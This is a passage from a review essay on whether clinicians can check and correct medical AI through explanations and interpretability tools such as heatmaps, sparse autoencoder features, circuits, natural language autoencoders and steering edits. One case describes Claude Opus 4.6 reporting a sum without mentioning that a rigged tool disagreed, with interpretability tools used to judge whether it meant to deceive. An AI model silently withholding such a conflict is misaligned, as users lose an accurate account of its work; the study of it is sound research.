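The Johns Hopkins team attributes its results to physicians trusting boxes without checking them. A box shows a radiologist where to look, and a radiologist who finds something there may agree with the AI sooner. This saves time and usually leads to the right diagnosis, but when the AI is wrong, it leads to a quick mistake. An eye-tracking experiment described in the imaging review fits this account, because physicians looked at the explanations no more when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

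Looking at the heatmap may not be enough either, because doctors can read their own reasons into it, which is the concern in the "false hope" argument. Jabbour said in the University of Michigan's article that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A doctor who sees a highlight on the bones may attribute it to imprecise software and keep the diagnosis, particularly if the patient's cough and fever fit pneumonia.

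Text is different in that it can contradict itself. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that people using ChatGPT to answer factual questions treated inconsistencies in its explanations as a sign that the answer was unreliable. A pharmacist reading a description of a model's internals could notice errors the same way, but only errors that make the description inconsistent.

Explanations also add work. To check a heatmap properly, a doctor must compare it with the scan and judge whether the marked area could support the diagnosis, which takes nearly as much effort as making the diagnosis unaided. Each added level of detail gave the breast cancer clinicians more to check, which may be why their accuracy fell.

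Experience seems to offer some protection against being misled by explanations. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from earlier research that almost all kinds of explanation change how much weight clinicians give AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. It also describes experiments on skin diseases in which explanations made lay people more likely to rely too much on the AI, while experienced primary care physicians resisted wrong advice better. Experiments with online workers may therefore exaggerate the danger for specialists. Junior doctors are a greater concern, because in the insulin study they gained the most from good explanations and lost the most from false ones.

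### What has helped

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies for overreliance into two groups. Some make people weigh the evidence for themselves, for instance by asking for their judgement before showing the AI's answer. Others help people understand the AI and how reliable it is, through explanations or statements of its certainty.

The two positive safety results in the imaging review belong mostly to the first group. The 16 doctors who did better with similar past cases used "frictional" AI, which deliberately slows the doctor down. Specialists benefited in particular, and the reviewers report no sign of complacency. The ten clinicians who saw arguments for and against a diagnosis used a "judicial" format, named after courtroom argument. This format also helped them match their trust to the AI's reliability.

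*Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) gives clearer figures on the effect of showing similar cases. Participants agreed with 73% of a model's wrong predictions about medical signals when they saw the ordinary display, and with 48% when they also saw the most similar earlier cases. Agreement with correct predictions was 64% with the ordinary display and 70% with similar cases, so people had not simply become more suspicious. They often responded to a wrong prediction by asking for more information about the signal or the patient rather than rejecting it outright, which is what a hospital would want. However, each condition included only four wrong predictions, and participants varied widely.

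The example images in the Johns Hopkins experiment had no such effect, perhaps because each was a textbook picture of the disease the AI had named, so it could only support the AI's answer. A set of similar past cases, by contrast, can include patients who turned out to have something else.

This idea could also be applied to mechanistic explanations. In the pregnancy example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for gallbladder disorders were active alongside those for preeclampsia. A display could show the findings that supported each diagnosis side by side, and the physician could choose between them before seeing the model's answer. Nobody has tested such a display with physicians, and it would fail if the model never represented the correct diagnosis.

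A clinic with 300 messages a day doesn't have time to argue both sides of each one, so doctors need a way to tell which outputs deserve the effort. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled study in which 272 participants received information about an AI's performance in one of five forms. Seeing the AI's record on similar earlier cases improved their decisions, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. Seeing its overall accuracy, which is what developers usually provide, did not. Participants who made better decisions did not report understanding the system any better, so understanding may not be necessary for deciding which outputs to scrutinize.

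Suppose the clinic's triage model is right on 90% of messages. A new message mentions warfarin, and the software finds 40 earlier messages about blood thinners for which a doctor later established the right answer. The model was right on 24 of them, or 60%. That figure gives the doctor a good reason to read the new message carefully, without knowing anything about the model's internals. A record of this kind could also have helped the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study, by showing that the biased model kept diagnosing pneumonia in earlier patients over 80 who did not have it.

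Showing people a model's past performance does not always help. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who saw a chart of the AI's past performance became slightly worse at following the AI only when it was right, although the change was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that the chart added complexity without explaining the model. Gurney and colleagues recommend that clinical systems show the model's record on similar cases, but a trial with physicians would be needed to show that the benefit carries over to patients.

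The record also needs data that many clinics lack. Someone has to find out what was really wrong with earlier patients, and a few cases give only a rough estimate. With 24 right out of 40, the model's true accuracy on such messages could be anywhere from about 45% to 75%. Someone also has to decide what counts as similar. Two messages about warfarin may have little in common if one patient has a bad knee and the other wants a repeat prescription. Interpretability specialists might help by grouping messages by which of the model's features they activate, though this remains untested with doctors. If no earlier patient took the drug, the software would have no record to show, and the doctor should treat that as a reason to check the answer.

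## Are the explanations experts can read true of the model?

When a clinic has no record of how its model handled similar messages, a doctor may use a mechanistic explanation of the model instead. The explanation will help only if it is true of the model. Few doctors could read the raw output of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or a full attribution graph, so a specialist or an AI system first has to label the features, prune the graph, or put the findings into words. Any of these steps can leave out something the model computed or add something it didn't.

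### Feature labels

*Explanations that Transfer* tested whether clinicians can use a feature's description to predict when it activates. The features came from a medical search system, which matches questions to passages. Five clinicians read a feature's description and a passage, then rated how likely the feature was to activate on that passage, from 1 ("definitely not") to 4 ("definitely yes"). Their averaged ratings were right for 27 of 30 passages. In the other three, the feature activated when the clinicians expected it not to. The area under the curve was 0.92, which means that in about 92% of comparisons, a passage that activated its feature got a higher rating than one that didn't.

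With only 30 passages, the true success rate could be from about 74% to 97%. A bigger limitation is that the researchers drew the 30 features from the 60 that scored best in an automated test, while the SAE they studied most closely has 3,072. In that test, a language model made the same kind of prediction for a much wider range of features. Its predictions correlated at 0.44 with what the features did, compared with 0.81 for the clinicians (0 is guessing and 1 is perfect). On five text collections that the SAE had not trained on, the correlation was between 0.23 and 0.33. The language model was small and its predictions were overcautious, so clinicians might do better than it did on ordinary features, but they were shown only high-scoring ones.

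One example from the same work shows how a label can mislead. For a question about how kidney stones affect quality of life, the active features included "quality of life", "kidney stones" and "pandemic impact". The top-ranked passage activated all three, although its quoted text is about kidney stones, not a pandemic. The labelling model was given only a few of the texts that activated each feature most strongly. Perhaps the texts for "pandemic impact" were about a pandemic, while the feature responds to the effects of any illness on people's lives. A doctor who took the label literally would think the system had confused two subjects.

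Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, are more critical of feature labels. They tried to reproduce Anthropic's published results using an open model, Llama 3.1, and publicly available SAEs. They could find features and steer the model with them, but they had difficulty distinguishing features with similar themes, and some features activated in unexpected ways. Judging by the title, one feature responded partly to spelling. A medical equivalent would be a feature labelled "heparin", a blood thinner, that also activates on "hepatitis", a liver disease. The clinicians' test would probably have missed this fault, because it wasn't designed to include near misses.

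Ronge and colleagues set two conditions for saying that a feature represents a concept. The feature must activate reliably when the concept appears in the input, and changing the feature must change the concept's role in the output. Automatic labels are based on activation alone, so researchers rely on steering, which means changing the feature's strength, to confirm them. Ronge and colleagues describe an Anthropic example in which researchers turned up a "transit infrastructure" feature to five times its highest recorded strength. When asked for the best way to get to a nearby shop, the model then answered "walk across the bridge" instead of "walk". This supports the label, but the feature never gets that strong in normal use. In their own tests, Ronge and colleagues found that the effects of steering depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context. They tested one small model,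 so the results may not hold for larger ones.

The medical search system avoids the need for steering because it uses the features themselves to rank passages. It scores a passage $p$ for a question $q$ by multiplying their feature strengths and adding up the products:

$$\text{score}(q, p) = \sum_i z_{q,i}\, z_{p,i}$$

Here $z_{q,i}$ and $z_{p,i}$ are the strengths of feature $i$ in the question and the passage, scaled so that a perfect match scores 1. "Pandemic impact" had a strength of 0.226 in the question and 0.139 in the top passage, so it added about 0.03 to a score of roughly 0.77. Because this contribution can be calculated directly, only the feature's label is in doubt.

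This makes the features useful for explaining errors. One question was which laboratory tests newborns need while taking retinoids, a group of drugs related to vitamin A. The passage with the answer, which recommended blood fat and liver function tests, ranked only 23rd. The "laboratory" feature was inactive, apparently because the passage never used the word, a mistake a clinician could understand without help.

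But this readability made the search less accurate. The version with 64 active features per text scored 57.1 on a standard 100-point measure of ranking quality, tested on the collection used for training, while a version trained the same way without the limit on active features scored 61.9. A chat model doesn't normally compute its answers from SAE features, so its developers avoid this loss. But they have to show separately that the model uses the features.

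### Circuits that leave out the errors

A circuit is a set of connected components said to carry out one behaviour. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) asked whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes as well as its successes. In their main example, GPT-2 small, an early language model, is given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary".

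To test a circuit, researchers replace the activity of everything outside it, for instance with averages from other prompts, and check what the remaining parts answer. The usual score compares how strongly the circuit and the full model favour the right name on average. On a scale where an empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 1, a well-known circuit of 26 attention heads, which earlier researchers had worked out by hand, scored 0.956. Zhang and colleagues instead calculated two rates of agreement:

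$$A_{\text{ok}} = P(\text{circuit and model agree} \mid \text{model is right})$$

$$A_{\text{err}} = P(\text{circuit and model agree} \mid \text{model is wrong})$$

| Circuit for the name task | Size | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Found automatically (ACDC) | 402 connections | 97.3% | 11.8% |
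| Found automatically (Edge Pruning) | about 260 connections | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| Found automatically (EAP-IG) | 6,498 connections | 99.1% | 41.7% |

The test allows only two answers, so a circuit that doesn't reproduce one of the model's errors gives the right name. These circuits are therefore better at the task than the model they are supposed to explain. This would be hard to see in an overall average because GPT-2 small rarely gets the task wrong. If it makes nine errors in 1,000 prompts, a circuit that is always right agrees with it 99.1% of the time. The circuit that reproduced the most errors was also by far the largest, with 6,498 connections, which is too many for anyone to read.

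The gap also appears where errors are common. Gemma 2, a small model from Google, got 38% of a set of difficult science questions wrong. On test questions, a circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of its right answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones. Some of the gap on such questions comes from close calls, where two answers score almost equally and a small simplification can change which one scores higher. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers that were equally close, one circuit for Llama 3.1 did no better on the right ones (46.7%) than on the wrong ones (54.9%), but the gap remained on the name task.

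Zhang and colleagues then searched for what the hand-built circuit was missing and added 63 nodes, each an attention head at a particular position in the sentence. On new prompts, the expanded circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, up from 14.2%, while its agreement with the model on right answers fell by less than half a percentage point. For one prompt, the circuit now gave the wrong name "Courtney", as the model had, instead of "Sara". Many of the model's errors therefore came from parts that the original circuit left out.

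This matters to a doctor who wants an explanation mainly to find mistakes. Suppose specialists produce a circuit in which the clinic's triage model infers a bleeding risk from a combination of two drugs. A pharmacist would rightly approve of this procedure and might conclude that the model handles such messages safely. But the messages it gets wrong may involve components outside the circuit. The pharmacist's approval would be good evidence about how the model succeeds, but the doctor would still know little about how often or why it fails.

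An attribution graph has an advantage here because researchers can make one for a particular wrong answer. But they prune most of the nodes, and Zhang and colleagues did not test whether pruned graphs explain wrong answers as well as right ones.

Describing a circuit in words doesn't add the parts of the model that the circuit leaves out. In *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations*, Mahale (2026) identified six attention heads that accounted for 61.4% of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name. Explanations written by a language model scored 64% higher on quality measures than explanations from a fixed template. The circuit-based explanations scored 100% for sufficiency, which measures whether the named parts are enough to produce the answer, but only 22% for comprehensiveness, which measures how much the answer suffers without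 those parts. Mahale attributes this gap to backup mechanisms in the model. A reader told that six heads produce the answer would naturally, but wrongly, expect the model to fail without them.

The model's confidence in an answer had almost no correlation (0.009) with whether the explanation of that answer was faithful. A doctor therefore couldn't assume that explanations of confident answers are more reliable.

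### Text that is right in theme and wrong in detail

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in words, and its descriptions can be wrong about the text the model has just read. In the couplet about the carrot, for example, the NLA's description referred to an earlier line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", that did not exist. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied such confabulations by running the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 then picked out the claims that could be checked against the text and judged whether they were true.

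Claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about names, quotations and other details. For a text on Korean historical records, the NLA's explanation identified the subject correctly but wrongly included a mention of a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Most false claims were, like this one, related to the text. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly level during training, even as the NLA improved at its main task of encoding activations in text.

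Getting the theme right may be enough for a researcher who wants to know roughly what a model is processing, but a pharmacist needs the details. If an NLA describes the warfarin message as "a patient on a blood thinner asking about paracetamol", the theme is right but paracetamol is the wrong drug, and the mistake changes how dangerous the message sounds. The pharmacist could catch this error by rereading the message, but it would be harder to tell whether the triage model had mistaken the drug for paracetamol or the NLA had invented the detail.

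Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried two ways of separating true claims from false ones. The simpler way is to look for repetition. They ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims in the final description were more likely to be true if they also appeared in the earlier ones. A pharmacist could use this rule without any training. But neighbouring activations contain much of the same information, so the ten descriptions are not independent, and an NLA might repeat the same mistake in several of them.

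The second way is to delete a claim $c$ from the description $z$ and measure how much worse the reconstruction of the activation $h$ becomes:

$$\Delta_c = \lVert h - \text{AR}(z \setminus c) \rVert_2^2 - \lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\text{AR}$ is the model that turns text back into an activation. If the error is 0.30 with the full description and 0.36 without "the patient takes a blood thinner", then $\Delta_c$ is 0.06, and the claim probably reflects something in the activation. On average, deleting true claims increased the error more than deleting false ones. But the results for individual texts were noisy, and false claims related to the subject also helped the reconstruction. A doctor would need the test to verify single claims, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call it only a weak way to do that.

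Both methods were tested on claims about the input, which anyone can check by reading it. NLAs are interesting because they also make claims about the model, such as "the model suspects a bleeding risk", which can't be checked that way. An NLA that is often wrong about the input could also be wrong about the model, but we can't infer one error rate from the other. Somewhat reassuringly, NLA descriptions generally agreed with the SAE features active at the same point, though this agreement is hard to measure because the descriptions are often more specific than the features.

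Making the descriptions easier to read also removes information. When a language model rewrote them to remove contradictions, or cut them to two or three sentences, the reconstructions became considerably worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected this because rewriting deletes content. Unfortunately, a busy doctor would want a short, consistent version.

### ELIA's check on its own explanations

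ELIA, the web application that narrates interpretability charts, tries to catch false claims before the user relies on them. After writing an explanation, Qwen2.5-VL-72B lists the factual claims in it. Software compares claims about numbers with the data behind the chart, and Qwen judges the more abstract claims. Eidt and Feldhus report the share of claims that passed:

| Part of ELIA | Share of claims verified |
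|---|---|
| Heatmaps of influential words | 86.8% to 91.8% |
| Comparison with kinds of task | 91.7% to 100% |
| Circuit graphs | 96.0% to 97.8% |

Altogether, 628 of 667 claims passed, or 94%. Comparing the numbers is useful because a language model can easily misread a chart. But the same model writes the text, chooses which claims to check and judges some of them. Eidt and Feldhus recognise this problem, so they gave Qwen strict rules for judging and used settings that make its answers repeatable, which they say effectively prevents it from confirming claims it made up. Repeatable settings alone don't prevent this, because a model that makes a mistake will repeat it under the same settings.

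Their published examples suggest that the rules were not strict enough. One explanation included the claim that the early layers mainly "dissect and encode the fundamental elements of the input text". The checker marked this as verified because it matched a "well-established general principle". This suggests the claim is true of language models in general, but it isn't evidence from the graph the user was looking at. A narrator could get a very high score by filling an explanation with textbook generalities.

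Feature labels cause a similar problem. ELIA verified a claim about a "country capitals" feature by matching it to the label "Identifying country capitals", but Qwen had written that label too, so the claim would pass even if the label was wrong. The verification rates therefore measure only how well the text matches the analysis, which may itself be wrong about the model. Eidt and Feldhus tested the analysis separately by switching off the features and paths it identified. This changed the model's output much more than switching off random ones, so the analysis had found parts that affect the output, although the experiment doesn't show that their labels are correct.

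A better check would use a different model to choose and judge the claims, and would require evidence from the chart for each one. The researchers could also plant false statements in the explanations and count how many the checker caught. Without that count, a 96% pass rate could mean that the explanations are accurate or that the checker passes false statements.

### Readers who overrate their understanding

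A doctor can also misread a faithful explanation without noticing. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 27 ophthalmologists often overrated their understanding of AI outputs, and they may have misread explanations in this way.

*Translating the machine* (Wysocki, Mak and colleagues, 2025) reports the original study. The participants were ten ophthalmic specialists, ten ophthalmic practitioners and seven oncologists, a more varied group than the review suggests. An interviewer introduced them to the basic ideas of AI, then showed them AI analyses of eye scans used to look for damage from cancer drugs. The abstract reports changes in trust but does not mention a gap between rated and measured understanding, so the review is the source for that finding.

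Explanations raised clinicians' trust when the AI's output agreed with expert opinion. In complex cases where the AI was wrong, experienced clinicians' trust fell, while less experienced clinicians gave mixed responses. The groups were small, but the difference suggests that recognising a bad explanation takes clinical experience. Participants generally agreed that they knew too little about working with AI and wanted more training.

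If clinicians overrate their understanding, researchers shouldn't use their ratings to decide whether an explanation is clear, but some still do. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* defines "model understanding" as clinicians' self-reported understanding of how the model makes predictions. On average, clinicians agreed that explanations increased their understanding, most strongly for explanations that scored parts of the input.

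### What an expert can check without a specialist

An explanation usually contains several kinds of claim, and an expert can check some of them much better than others. The table shows this for the message about warfarin and ibuprofen.

| Claim | Can a pharmacist check it alone? |
|---|---|
| The patient takes ibuprofen | Yes, by reading the message |
| Ibuprofen and warfarin together can cause bleeding | Yes, from professional knowledge |
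| Feature 4127 responds to blood thinners | Partly, by trying new passages, if the software shows when the feature is active |
| The urgent advice depends on the ibuprofen | Largely, by changing the drug and running the model again |
| The bleeding-risk feature led to the urgent advice | No, a specialist has to alter the feature |
| The graph leaves out nothing important | No, a specialist has to examine what the pruning removed and what the tracing missed |

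The pharmacist is probably better than a specialist at choosing the new passages, because someone who knows drug names would think of trying "hepatitis" on a heparin feature. Running the model again can also expose a false explanation. If the advice stays just as urgent after the pharmacist replaces ibuprofen with a harmless skin cream, the explanation about combining two drugs is wrong or incomplete. If the urgency disappears, the explanation could be right, but so could several others, such as that the model reacts to the word "ibuprofen" alone.

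A case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows what a specialist adds. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, and the NLA's descriptions included references to deception. A maths teacher could confirm that 491 is correct, but not whether the model had planned to deceive the user. The researchers noticed that the references appeared only when the model gave its answer. They then made an attribution graph, which indicated that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool and relied more on its own result than on the tool's. They concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned a deception. The graph is good evidence of where the number came from but only indirect evidence about deception, so even the specialists had to settle that question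 by interpretation.

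## Can experts correct a model, or learn from it, through its internals?

A pharmacist who finds out why the triage model missed a drug interaction will want to stop it from missing others. Barez's proposed system would turn the pharmacist's objection into a change inside the model, which helps only if such changes correct more answers than they make wrong. If a model is better than its users, experts might also learn from studying its internals.

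### Four attempts to fix missed hazards

Basu and colleagues tried to correct two models on their 400 triage cases, of which 144 contained a hazard. Qwen 2.5 7B caught 65 of the hazards (45%), and Steerling-8B caught 51 (35%). The researchers edited the models' internals while the models answered.

In Steerling-8B, the researchers overwrote scores in the concept layer. For each case, they chose the 20 concepts that best separated caught from missed hazards and set all 20 scores to the same value. In Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer and found 3,695 features whose activity differed between hazards and harmless cases. They set the top 20 features to their average level in caught hazards, then to twice that level.

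The other two methods use almost the same edit. Both take Qwen's average activation over the hazards it caught, subtract the average over those it missed, and add the resulting direction to the activation at the last token, with strength $\alpha$:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\frac{\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{caught}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{missed}}}{\lVert \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{caught}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{missed}} \rVert}$$

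One method edits layer 22. The researchers chose that layer with the "logit lens", which ranks possible next words from each layer's activation. Words such as "emergency" never came near the top, even for hazards that Qwen went on to detect. Their average rank at the last layer was about 13,000 out of 152,000, so a doctor reading these rankings would have seen no warning. The other method edits layer 23, which the researchers chose with a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to test what information they contain.

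| Edit | Misses fixed | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B: hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B: random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: SAE features raised | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: direction added at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: direction added at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: direction added at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

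The Steerling-8B rows cover only the cases a physician wrote for the study. Editing the relevant concepts worked no better than editing random ones. Of the five fixed values the researchers tried for the hazard concepts, zero worked best, which is the opposite of what a doctor would try. The chosen concepts had almost the same average score for hazards the model caught (0.053) as for those it missed (0.051), so the concept layer gave little indication of what had gone wrong.

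The best edit to Qwen fixed 15 more cases than it broke, but it left three-quarters of the misses uncorrected. Even this result may be too favourable, because the researchers calculated the direction from the same cases on which they tested it. They also ran out of computing time before trying a random direction at strength 10. At strength 5, a random direction fixed three misses and broke nine detections, so the calculated direction probably has a real effect.

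The table counts only hazards. An edit that pushes a model towards urgent advice could also make it raise more false alarms, and the paper gives no figures for this. Before any edits, 18 of Qwen's 21 alarms on the 200 real patient messages were false.

### What the probe detected

Basu and colleagues conclude that Qwen internally represents many hazards it fails to report. They base this on the probe at layer 23, which reached an area under the curve (AUROC) of 0.98, so it scored a hazard above a harmless case about 98% of the time. They subtract the 45% of hazards that Qwen caught from this 98% and call the 53-point difference a "knowledge-action gap".

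That subtraction mixes two measures, a ranking score and a share of hazards caught. Measured by accuracy, the probe was right about 385 of the 400 cases (96%) and Qwen about 281 (70%), a gap of 26 points. Unlike Qwen, the probe had also learned from physicians' labels on cases from this dataset.

The dataset also gave the probe an easy clue. A physician wrote half of the cases, and the other half were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The written cases include 132 of the 144 hazards, and the real messages include 188 of the 256 harmless cases. A probe that detected only the source, and called every written case a hazard, would be right about 91.7% of the hazards and 73.4% of the harmless cases. The AUROC of such a yes-or-no rule is the average of the two:

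$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{132}{144} + \frac{188}{256}\right) \approx 0.83$$

This rule would have an accuracy of 80%, better than Qwen's, without any information about medicine.

The source can't explain the whole result, though. Of the 36,864 possible pairs of a hazard and a harmless case, 11,232 have both cases from the same source. Even if the probe ranked every pair from different sources correctly, it would have to rank about 94% of the same-source pairs correctly to reach 0.98. It must therefore have detected something that separates hazards from harmless cases within a source.

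The probe may be detecting little more than vocabulary. At layer 0, where the model has hardly begun to combine words, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.96 and was right about 382 cases, only three fewer than at layer 23. A message that mentions an overdose or a swollen throat is likely to describe a hazard, and a program that counts words could learn this. Basu and colleagues could test this explanation by training such a program for comparison and by reporting the probe's score separately for each source. Until then, the results show that Qwen's activations contain clues to the hazards, but not that Qwen recognises the danger and fails to act.

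Qwen may also have caught some of the hazards it was scored as missing. The scoring software looked for phrases such as "call your doctor" and overlooked "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A broader list of phrases raised Qwen's score from 45% of hazards caught to 73%. The researchers note that the original list was applied equally before and after each edit. But an edit that only changed "contact the patient's healthcare provider" to "call your doctor" would still have counted as a correction.

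The SAE result is also weak evidence against SAEs in general. The researchers trained their SAE on 62,662 tokens, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features. They chose features for their association with hazards, but many of those features may have responded to the style of the written cases rather than the hazards.

The study is therefore good evidence that a doctor can't rely on quick edits like these to correct a small model. It is weaker evidence about larger models, better SAEs or the changes to the weights that Barez proposes. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a separate alarm that sends doubtful messages to a person. This wouldn't require editing the model, but the alarm would first have to work on real messages, and the study included only 12 real messages with hazards.

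### Removing a shortcut by hand

An earlier paper, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), reported much better results with a simpler fault. It introduced SHIFT, a method in which a person examines the features behind a classifier's decisions and removes the ones that should not matter.

They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could learn to recognise gender instead of profession. SHIFT then works as follows:

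1. Estimate how much each SAE feature affects the classifier's answers. If $m$ is the classifier's error and $a$ is the feature's strength, the effect of switching the feature off is roughly

$$\text{effect} \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(0 - a)$$

2. Keep the features with the largest effects. Here there were 67.
3. Have a person look at each feature, with the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more or less likely, and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
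4. Switch off the irrelevant features. Here there were 55.
5. If necessary, train the classifier again on the same data with those features still off.

In step 1, if a feature has a strength of 2 and the error falls by 0.3 for each unit of strength, switching the feature off raises the error by about 0.6. (Marks and colleagues used a more accurate version that averages the slope over ten points.)

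The table shows results on a set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column shows the classifier's accuracy on whichever of the four groups it did worst on.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
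| 55 features removed by hand | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Same, then trained again | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Removing features by hand eliminated most of the classifier's reliance on gender. After further training, the classifier was about as good as one trained on balanced data, although its own training data contained no biographies of male nurses or female professors. Choosing features by human judgement worked at least as well as choosing them automatically with gender labels from the balanced set. Marks and colleagues tried to remove single neurons in the same way but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

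The researchers judged the features themselves. They were interpretability specialists who had built the gender shortcut into the data, so they knew what to look for. The judgements also required only everyday knowledge, such as that a model shouldn't label someone a nurse because of the word "she". The experiment is therefore good evidence that human judgement about features can correct a model, but it leaves open whether a pharmacist could do the same for drug interactions. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports better results from SHIFT with more specialised SAEs, but it doesn't answer this question because it replaced the human judge with automatic feature selection.

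Medical shortcuts will often be harder to judge than gender was. Age matters for pneumonia, so a doctor who found the age bias in Jabbour and colleagues' model would want to reduce the influence of age rather than remove it, but SHIFT only switches features off. The judge can also miss a shortcut if it lies in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. In Pythia-70M, this part accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance.

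SHIFT and the triage edits differ in ways that may explain their different results. Marks and colleagues used SHIFT to remove a bad reason for an answer, while Basu and colleagues used the triage edits to try to strengthen a good reason that the model was not using. Marks and colleagues also chose features by their effect on the answer and edited several layers, while Basu and colleagues chose features by their association with hazards and edited one layer.

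The triage study's SAE edit changed no answers. Basu and colleagues think later layers compensated for it, but the edit could also have never properly reached the model. If the study passed Qwen's activations through an imperfect SAE, at least a few answers should probably have changed, even with random features. Marks and colleagues severely disrupted Pythia-70M by leaving out what the SAEs failed to rebuild, though they did this throughout the model.

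Researchers could test SHIFT with domain experts by planting a medical shortcut in a triage classifier and giving the classifier's features to pharmacists who don't know what the shortcut is. A second group of pharmacists could propose fixes after seeing only the classifier's mistakes. Comparing the two groups would show whether the features help.

### Finding chess concepts in AlphaZero

The best-known attempt to teach experts something from a model's internals comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its network for ideas that human players lack, then tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*).

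They started with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, enough for the stronger one to score about 61% against the weaker. The choice of move in these positions probably depends on something AlphaZero learned late in training.

From each position, AlphaZero searched ahead. The researchers kept the line of play it rated best and several lines it rated lower, and recorded the activations at each position along the way. They then looked for a vector $v$ that scores the best line at least as high as the others at every step:

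$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^{\top} z_t^{+} \geq v^{\top} z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every step } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the activation at step $t$ of the best line, and $z_t^{-}$ is the activation at the same step of a worse line. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries favours a vector with few non-zero entries. A vector of zeros would satisfy the conditions as written, so the calculation also needs a minimum difference between the two sides. If AlphaZero chose its plan to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Each vector is a candidate concept, and other positions that satisfy its conditions serve as examples of it.

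Most candidates were useless, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions, trained it on some examples of the concept, and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

The second filter was novelty. The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and extracted a set of basic directions from each. They then tested how well each set could rebuild the concept vector:

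$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^{\text{human}} \Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^{\text{AZ}} \Big\rVert^2$$

If the human directions leave an error of 0.30 and AlphaZero's leave 0.25, the novelty score is 0.05. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every number of directions $k$ the researchers tried. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 20 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

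A positive score means that AlphaZero's games express the concept better than grandmasters' games do. It doesn't prove that the concept is new to grandmasters, who may know it but avoid it as too risky. The two sets of games also spanned a fairly similar number of independent directions. At one late layer, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 and human games spanned 7,857.

Another chess model provides some evidence that strong play depends on unfamiliar concepts. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level and found that its early layers represented human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. In deeper layers, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%. The deeper layers may contain concepts that people have no names for, or they may just drop information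 that is no longer useful once the network has nearly selected a move.

### Whether the grandmasters learned the concepts

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. In the first phase, each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In the second, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play. In the third, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first or third phase at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

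| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

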